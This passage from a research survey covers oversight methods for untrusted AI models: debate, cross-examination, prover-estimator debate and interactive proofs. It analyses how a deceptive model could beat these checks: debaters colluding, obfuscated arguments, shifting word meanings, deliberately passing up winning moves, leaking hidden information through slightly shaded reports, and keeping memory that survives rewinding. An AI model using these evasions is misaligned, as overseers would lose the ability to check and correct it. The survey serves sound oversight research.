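These figures are rough because each type contributed at most about 30 questions. When people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour. People could therefore answer every subtask correctly without learning anything about deception.

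GPT-5-mini lost the point of the question even without a hidden motive. An overseer writing the subtasks would probably have kept that point, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats two questions as open problems: how to preserve the purpose of oversight when dividing a task, and which tasks can be usefully divided at all.

When people know the procedure for a task, dividing it into subquestions themselves can work very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. People supplied the strategy, and each copy saw only that strategy, the current position and the previous move. Copies voted on every move until one option was three votes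 ahead, and they finished the puzzle without a mistake.

If each copy is right with probability p, and all wrong copies choose the same wrong move, the right move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead in votes. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 per cent, whereas without voting there would be about a thousand wrong moves.

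### Whether copies fail independently

The formula assumes that one copy's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. But with roughly one error per thousand moves, each run would have made only about ten errors, too few to reveal an occasional shared mistake. In the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues found many more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong than they would expect if errors were independent. There were fewer such moves when they discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which suggests that some shared mistakes come from recognisable confusion.

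Copies share far more mistakes on questions that mislead them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. If ρ is this correlation, N copies are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. Training on people's preferences caused part of the correlation, raising it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model.

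Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and the more accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

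*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can look dependent merely because the same questions are hard for all of them. This matters for explaining the correlation, but it doesn't much help an overseer who wants copies to correct one another on hard questions.

These studies gave every copy the same question, whereas the copies in iterated amplification answer different ones. Suppose each of three subanswers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring candidate F. All three will wrongly favour F in one case in a thousand if the errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they all come from the same mistaken belief about F's chemical family. A hidden preference for F could have the same effect, as it could with several boxed oracles. Narrow subquestions make it harder for the copies to recognise which answers would help F, but they don't prevent honest mistakes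 that the copies share. Random checks are more likely to expose a shared mistake, though, because it produces several wrong subanswers at once.

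## Debate and cross-examination

Iterated amplification needs an overseer who can think of the right subquestions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed leaving most of that work to two untrusted models with opposing interests. The overseer sets the question and judges the result, but the models' arguments determine which point the overseer ends up examining. A debate has four steps:

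1. The overseer puts a question to two models.
2. Each model states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The overseer reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things. One model's gain is the other's loss.

The purpose is to train models to answer honestly. After training, people can stop after the second step and take the answer.

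### Why a rival may choose the next question

Suppose the director of the drug laboratory asks whether to test candidate C or candidate F. Alice, the first debater, recommends F because it lowers blood pressure slightly more. Bob recommends C because F killed 31 per cent of the liver cells in a laboratory test. Alice replies that those cells received ten times the planned dose. Bob then quotes the line in the laboratory's records showing that they received the planned dose. The director only has to read that line to see who is right.

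The director did not need to know that drugs can damage the liver, because Bob had a reason to bring it up. The overseer might therefore be able to give up the choice of follow-up questions safely, since Alice doesn't gain control of them. Bob wins only if Alice loses, so he should steer the debate towards the weakest point in her case. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best move depends on a vast number of possible games, but a novice can watch two experts play one game, count the score, and learn something about which of them chose better moves.

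"AI safety via debate" claims that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and says that only experiments can settle whether this is true. The method depends on that claim and on the debaters wanting to beat each other. Two models that both favoured F could agree on it, as the boxed oracles could. The reward discourages this, because either model could win by arguing against F, but it would not deter a model that cared more about F than about winning.

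Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The program identified 59.4 per cent of digits from random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9 per cent. But when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a wrong digit at the start, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tests what happens when debaters select evidence, but not when they make it up.

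### What debate can settle in theory

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Alice gives a total and says how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 100 rounds one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge tests one number instead of about 10³⁰, and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

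"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate with an efficient judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who reads a single model's proof can settle only problems whose proofs are short enough to check directly. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, storing only one transcript at a time.

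The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the result shows which answers a judge can certify, but not whether a model could learn to find them.

### OpenAI's debates about physics

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two experts, one honest and one defending a wrong answer, in front of a judge who knew less than either. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that are tricky but need little mathematics. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble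 melts.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. They set the target this high so that honesty would have a clear advantage, not just a measurable one. In free-text debates, even smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

The main problem was that the dishonest debater could take control of the questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked the honest debater a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well by being the first to break the problem down, in a misleading way, and then making claims that were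 individually true. The honest debater then ended up attacking their account instead of giving a better one.

Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims each, then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or challenge an objection. The next round deals with only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The team had not settled who should choose the objection, so as a precaution they let the dishonest debater choose it.

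This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still change the meaning of a word. Each side had only 250 characters per round for its argument, too few to define every term. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does sink lower, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument being challenged.

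### Questions to copies that cannot confer

Cross-examination is meant to remedy ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything said since, and show the judge the copy's answer.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims nine, on the grounds that there are five up to 10 and four above. The honest debater replies that there are only four up to 10. To defend the figure of five, the dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. Whether that is true depends on what "between" means:

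| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in that range? | Do three and two add up to five primes? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 counts | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 appears in both groups |
| 5 does not count | No, only 7 | They would if both figures were right |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater can wait to see which part is challenged and then pick the meaning that protects it. So the honest debater first asks a saved copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy, which doesn't know which part will be challenged, answers that the range starts above 5. The honest debater then challenges the claim about two primes, and the judge just has to check that 7 is the only prime in the range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead.

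If an argument contains only one ambiguous word, the honest debater can ask about it during the debate. Cross-examination matters more when there are more ambiguities than the judge has time to read about. The questioning happens outside the main exchange, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. A debater may ask a copy of the opponent the same question several times, say ten, and quote the most useful answer, so inconsistent answers are risky. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so for human debates the team suggested replaying the debate from an earlier point or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Restoring a model's saved state is easy, and some proof systems question a single model in a similar way by rewinding it.

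### Why questioning copies extends the theory

Suppose Alice claims that a program will print "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the program's memory is too large to describe to the judge. In an ordinary debate, she can only summarise the memory's state halfway through. Many exact states fit her summary, so whichever half of the run Bob attacks, she can choose a state that makes that half look correct.

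With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice for any single digit in the memory at any step. The copy dates from the start of the debate and doesn't know which step is in dispute, so copies can give consistent answers only if they all rely on the same complete record of the run. Alice is in effect committed to this enormous record, though nobody writes it down. If the run doesn't end in "yes", the record must contain a step that breaks the program's rules. Bob can find this step by repeatedly halving the run, as with the primes, and the judge has to check only a few digits. If Alice changes one of those digits, she contradicts her own copy.

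Cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. For a problem in NEXP, the proof that the answer is "yes" may be exponentially longer than the question. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* uses a similar analysis to place a form of iterated amplification between PSPACE and NEXP, in the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

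The proof again assumes that computing power is unlimited and that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues also worry that training might never settle down. Alice does best if her copies agree with one another but surprise Bob, even though Bob may be a copy of the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no way to agree on it secretly. They suspect that such a game has no stable solution.

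Cross-examination also does little to stop a debater from choosing accurate statements for their side effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. By shading each report slightly up or down, the debater can win the debate while conveying information about something the judge never asked about. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the laboratory, a debater could defend C using only true statements, but choose ones that make a particular supplier look unreliable. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner also check for shading that persists over several rounds, which reduces the leak but does not eliminate it.

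### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All of this assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, but in the physics debates the honest debater often couldn't. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was fairly sure that a dishonest argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, was wrong. But she couldn't find the mistake, so when she argued the honest side she didn't know which step to challenge.

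In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly how large the factors are, and factoring such a number is extremely hard.

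The trick works for ordinary claims too. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that candidate F is safe for the liver. She picks a related statement that might well be true, such as "an impurity killed the cells in the test", and asserts both that statement and "if an impurity killed the cells, F is safe". Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which if nobody knows whether an impurity killed the cells. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. If Bob can do no better than pick at random, he has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

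The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments often look the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped part of an honest argument about one physics problem, and it had about 30 steps when less than half of it was filled in. The largest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step, which is too much to expect of someone who isn't a physicist. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied.

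This undoes much of debate's theoretical promise. If the debaters have limited computing power, the overseer can trust only arguments that are short enough for them to search completely or robust to many mistakes. Barnes and Christiano think that no such argument exists for many important decisions. An expert may know the right answer from long experience but be unable to explain it in steps that a layperson could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument, but this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

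### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
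4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives new probabilities. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, she gains reward at his expense.
5. The process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Alice also gets a reward at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's estimate, so she has a reason to give an answer he finds probable.

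Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true, so he is badly wrong only about the false one. Because Alice can't identify it, she will usually pick a true subclaim, where he is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

Alice, the model whose claim is in doubt, now chooses the next question, but she can gain from that choice only by exposing an error in Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can produce estimates in which Alice finds no useful errors on average, without using vastly more computation than she does. Their bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so Alice has to split her claims into small groups.

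Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent probability of being true. He has then rejected a true claim while being only slightly wrong about each part of it. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole.

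A number, ρ, measures this. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

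With these definitions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the usual guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims can expect at least a certain reward whatever Bob does. Soundness means that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward down even if her argument is unstable. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision fixed the error.

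An unstable argument loses even when its conclusion is true, which is inconvenient but safe. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument for a proof-checking program and debate only the rest. The stability requirement seems reasonable for the drug laboratory, because a director should be wary of a recommendation that would fail if any one of forty measurements were wrong.

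### Choosing subclaims at random

The soundness guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only on average over many questions, so a false answer to a particular question may still win. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, which makes training harder. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

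Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If most of the 99 actually oppose it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice had named only 50 supporting papers, an error about one of them could make her claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He could instead object that her argument was too sensitive to a single error.

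If ρ is 4 at each of three levels of splitting, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 debates would then catch it 99 per cent of the time, whereas the full tree would have 99³, or nearly a million, claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black-box function, so a much better protocol would have to assume something about how people judge.

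Bob picks each subclaim with a probability calculated from Alice's own statements, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is. A trusted program could presumably pick subclaims the same way, which would give the choice of questions back to the overseer. A skilled opponent would still help, because it could go straight to any flaw it recognised.

### What a safety case would need from debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlined such an argument for a model trained by debate. They consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy of the model works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research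 paper. Another copy is an oracle that advises the staff and cannot run code.

The argument has four parts:

1. Training has made the model play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after release, because debates and training continue.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster in this setting.

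The first part fails if a model deliberately avoids winning moves, for example by never using a counterargument it is trying to hide from people. Training can't reinforce a move the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way, and say nobody yet knows how to get it.

For the second part, debate has to reward honesty even when the debaters have realistic amounts of computing power. For this, the researchers rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption. They also need judges whose mistakes are mostly random, because a model could learn to exploit a bias that judges share. They expect this to be among the hardest requirements to meet. In later experiments, such as those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the effect of debate varied between judges.

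Prover-estimator debate also gives up cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debater could define a word differently from one subclaim to the next, and that a person who judges only the last subclaim might never notice. UK AISI's open problems include how to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without letting obfuscated arguments back in.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Even a complete case would cover only settings that can tolerate a few mistakes, which excludes the drug laboratory with its single animal test. The separate argument for the oracle copy would still have to address persuasion, blackmail and misleading advice.

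## Proof systems with one untrusted prover

Debate works only if at least one of the two models argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that the models also need equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and that developers may not be able to ensure either. The alternative is to question a single model under rules that expose false claims however the model behaves.

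Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The rules must be complete, meaning that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover follows them. They must also be sound, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. Here the prover is the untrusted model, and the verifier is the overseer or a program acting for the overseer. Soundness doesn't depend on the model's aims, so the overseer doesn't need to know them.

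### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. In graphs with thousands of points, such differences can be very hard to find.

Anyone can prove that two graphs are the same by showing the relabelling. But nobody knew of a short written proof that two graphs are different when Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), described an interactive one. In its simplest form, each round has three steps:

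1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a 1/2 chance of answering correctly. A lying prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

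The verifier can grade the answers only because it tossed the coin and already knows the right answer, and it never learns how to tell the graphs apart.

Goldreich and colleagues note that if the verifier makes no random choices, an interactive proof can establish nothing that a short written proof couldn't. The prover could work out every question in advance and hand over a transcript of the whole conversation. Choosing the questions gives the verifier extra power only when the prover can't foresee them.

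### Secret and public coins

The graph proof fails if the prover can see the coin. But in 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof with secret coins into one where the verifier sends its coin tosses openly. The conversion adds two messages.

For graphs, the idea is to count. Shuffling two different graphs in every possible way gives, with suitable counting, twice as many results as shuffling two graphs that are the same. The verifier announces a random test that very few results pass, and the prover has to produce a result that passes. The prover succeeds about twice as often if the graphs are different, and enough repetitions make this difference in success rate clear.

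So the timing of the coin toss matters more than its secrecy. The drug laboratory's director could use a public lottery to choose which of the memo's measurements to check, as long as the draw took place after the model submitted the memo.

The conversion may be impractical for real models, which have limited computing power. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, explain that it can make an honest prover's work grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that, if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no general conversion can avoid this without using the internal workings of the original prover or verifier. Keeping the questions secret can therefore still be useful, because it may let an honest model prove its claim with a realistic amount of work.

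### Why human judgment breaks the classical theorems

With one prover, a verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches, but the proof turns the task into algebra. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The resulting formula also has a value at numbers that have no logical meaning, such as x = 17. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a question about a random point will probably catch a prover that lies about the formula.

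Suppose that one step of the task requires a toxicologist to judge whether the liver cells on a slide are damaged. The toxicologist can judge any real slide, but no slide corresponds to an input such as "17 times true". Human judgment is a black-box function, so the verifier has no formula to extend. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, UK AISI's alignment team holds that a proof system must work with any black-box function to be relevant to AI safety. Debate's theorem meets this requirement because it doesn't need the algebra.

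*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover method can greatly reduce the verifier's work on every task. For any t, some t-step task consults a random black-box function in a way that forces the verifier to consult it about t times too. This holds even if the verifier can base its questions on earlier answers and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

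A simplified version of their argument applies to the laboratory. Suppose there are 900 slides, and the model claims that an even number of them show damage. Changing the result for any one slide changes whether the total is even or odd. A dishonest model can therefore pick a slide at random, pretend it had the opposite result, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest model.

Unless the verifier asks the toxicologist about that slide, everything it sees matches an honest proof about a slightly different set of slides. If it checks 90 slides, it finds the lie 10 per cent of the time. A verifier that accepts honest proofs at least two-thirds of the time will therefore accept this false one at least 57 per cent of the time. To lower that figure to a third, it would have to check at least 300 slides, a third of the total, and that fraction stays the same however many slides there are.

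### Tasks that tolerate some wrong answers

The even-or-odd question is an extreme case because changing any one answer changes the result. *How to Avoid Debate* considers only robust tasks, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the black-box answers change. It argues that this condition is natural when people give the answers. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that one mistaken answer could reverse doesn't mean very much.

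Suppose the director asks whether more than half of 2,000 slides show damage, and in fact 1,100 do. A model that wants to deny this must misreport at least 100 slides, or 5 per cent. The verifier can take advantage of this in three steps:

1. The model commits itself to an answer for every slide.
2. The model proves that those answers lead to its conclusion.
3. The verifier picks slides at random, asks the toxicologist about them, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

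If at least 5 per cent of the answers are false, 59 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5 per cent. Ninety checks bring this below 1 per cent. In general, q checks miss a false result with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, where ε is the fraction of wrong answers the task can tolerate. This bound doesn't depend on the number of slides, so 59 checks would work as well for two million slides as for 2,000.

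As in the graph proof, the model has to commit itself before the verifier's random choice.

A hash tree can commit the model to its list of answers without the verifier reading the whole list. The model uses a hash function to turn each answer into a short fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one is left, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier later asks about slide 412, the model must supply the answer and about 11 intermediate fingerprints linking it to the one it sent. To change the answer, the model would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which should take far more computing power than it has. A second cryptographic technique lets the model prove that the hidden list leads to its conclusion.

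*How to Avoid Debate* also gives a version without cryptography, which is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Some questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, the laboratory might ask how severe the damage is only for slides that show some, so a lie about whether a slide shows damage changes which later questions arise. This version works through these layers of questions one at a time, and the number of checks grows with the number of layers.

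Some black-box functions have enough mathematical structure that the task doesn't need to be robust. For example, a database can be extended into a polynomial, and the verifier can compare the model's claims with it at a single random point. If the claims are false anywhere, they will almost certainly be false at that point. This makes the classical trick usable again, but not for the toxicologist, who has no answer to give at such a point.

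### Restoring the model before every question

Guan and colleagues replace the hash tree with rewinding. Their method has five steps:

1. The model carries out the whole task, including every black-box judgment, and keeps a complete record.
2. The model rewrites the record in an error-correcting code, and the verifier saves the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for a few positions in the coded record, restoring the saved state before each question. It uses them to check that the recorded steps are valid and lead to the claimed result.
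4. The verifier picks some of the judgments at random, recovers them from the record with the model's help, and puts the same questions to the real judge.
5. The verifier accepts only if everything matches.

The code makes it possible to check millions of steps by reading a few positions. One false step would be easy to miss in an ordinary record, but after encoding, two records that differ in a single step differ in a large share of their positions.

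Rewinding stops the model from adjusting its answers to fit earlier questions. Suppose the verifier asks about position 412, restores the saved state, and then asks about position 1,377. The model's second answer can depend only on the saved state and the second question. The saved state therefore determines what the model would say about every position before the verifier chooses any of them. This commits the model as firmly as a printed record would, although the verifier never receives the whole record.

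The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same state and question always produce the same answer. If the model uses random numbers, the saved state has to include them.

When a task tolerates 5 per cent wrong answers, one run needs 36 questions to the judge and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. The verifier can restore the model to its original state and repeat the procedure. With 13 runs, which need 468 questions to the judge, the probability that a false claim passes every run is less than 1 in 1.5 million.

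Questioning separate copies of the model has a similar effect to rewinding it. Cross-examination also uses copies, but here the verifier asks the questions and no honest opponent is needed. Guan and colleagues also compare rewinding with an older kind of proof, where the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate. The standard way to turn a rewindable proof into a two-prover one divides the guaranteed chance of catching a lie by the number of questions. If asking a rewound model 100 questions catches a lie two-thirds of the time, the two-prover version is guaranteed only a 1 in 150 chance of catching it.

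| Method | What the task must be like | Provers it works against | Questions to the black-box function |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Avoid Debate*, without cryptography | Robust | All | Grows with 1/ε and with the number of layers |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, with a hash tree | Robust | Those that can't break the cryptography | Grows with 1/ε |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, for structured functions | Uses a function that extends to a polynomial | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 |
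| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | Robust | All that the verifier can fully restore | Grows with 1/ε |

Guan and colleagues question whether oversight of AI should depend on cryptography, whose security rests on unproven assumptions. They cite AI-written papers from October 2026, still under review, that report a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are to solve. If those results hold, they would imply a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic.

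Rewinding also reduces the prover's work. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a leading proof system for ordinary computations, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding, which made the prover about twice as fast. One reason is that Flock's prover can retry in private until it gets favorable challenges, so Flock needs a very large safety margin. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees, so a smaller margin is enough.

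### Checking 67 million judgments with 80 questions

To test the method, Guan and colleagues used the judge from the first debate experiment, the program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. They ran the judge on many random six-pixel views of one image, checking each time whether it classified the image as a particular digit. The overall result was "yes" if the judge output "yes" for more than half of the views.

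The researchers wrote the task as a circuit, a diagram of simple logical steps, with one black-box gate for each view. They used 50 images and increased the number of gates from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. They capped the chance of accepting a false result at 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to compute the result directly.

| Black-box gates | Verifier's questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
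|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| About 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of questions barely changed because the tolerance for wrong answers stayed at 30 to 32 per cent. At that level, about 76 checks are enough to reach the target. It would take about 550 at 5 per cent and about 2,800 at 1 per cent.

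Checking became faster than recomputing at about seven million gates. The threshold is this high because the researchers had computed all the judge's answers in advance, and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. With a human judge, checking would be worthwhile for much smaller circuits. If each judgment took a minute, 76 questions would take just over an hour, compared with more than four hours for 256 judgments and about 1,100 hours for 65,536.

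The error rate of one in a trillion comes from the mathematical proof, since measuring it would take too many trials. The prover was an ordinary program, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a language model. The task also didn't need a prover, because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier could estimate a simple majority by asking the judge about roughly the same number of random views. The method becomes useful when a task requires more than counting the answers, or when early answers are used to choose later questions.

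### Memory that survives rewinding

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything where rewinding doesn't erase it. A model that could write to a file or contact another computer could record that the verifier had asked about position 412, then make its answer about position 1,377 consistent with its earlier answer. Even access to a clock could undermine the guarantee, because the model might give different answers at different times. Rewinding therefore needs much of the isolation that boxing provides, and the verifier or someone it trusts must control the machine.

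The form of the questions also matters. In the boxed-oracle designs, the overseer remembered earlier conversations and could reveal them through later questions. The proof system avoids this by letting the overseer ask only for numbered positions, whose answers the saved state has already fixed. If the overseer asked in free text, it could word the same question differently after hearing an earlier answer. The model could then respond to the wording instead of answering from one fixed record.

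Guan and colleagues do not count the resources needed to save and restore the model. Their method restores it before every question about the record, and for a large model each restoration means copying a lot of data.

### Which tasks are robust

*How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic tasks tolerate wrong answers. Its example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage out of 500 is bad, a model can call the contract sound by lying about only that passage. The verifier would have to check 475 passages to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the bad one.

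*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy could make tasks robust, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes but not with the contract. If five people judge each passage, there are 2,500 answers, and the model has to falsify only three of them to hide the bad passage. The verifier would need about 1,580 checks for the same 95 per cent chance. The director could ask an easier question, such as whether fewer than a tenth of the passages need correcting, but one bad passage may be what the client is worried about.

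The overseer also must know how robust the task is before choosing the number of checks. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated robustness from all the judge's answers, which an overseer wouldn't have. They also selected images for which the 256-view circuit could tolerate at least one wrong answer in eight. If only 1,010 of the 2,000 slides showed damage, a model could hide the majority by misreporting ten slides, and 59 checks would miss all ten about 74 per cent of the time.

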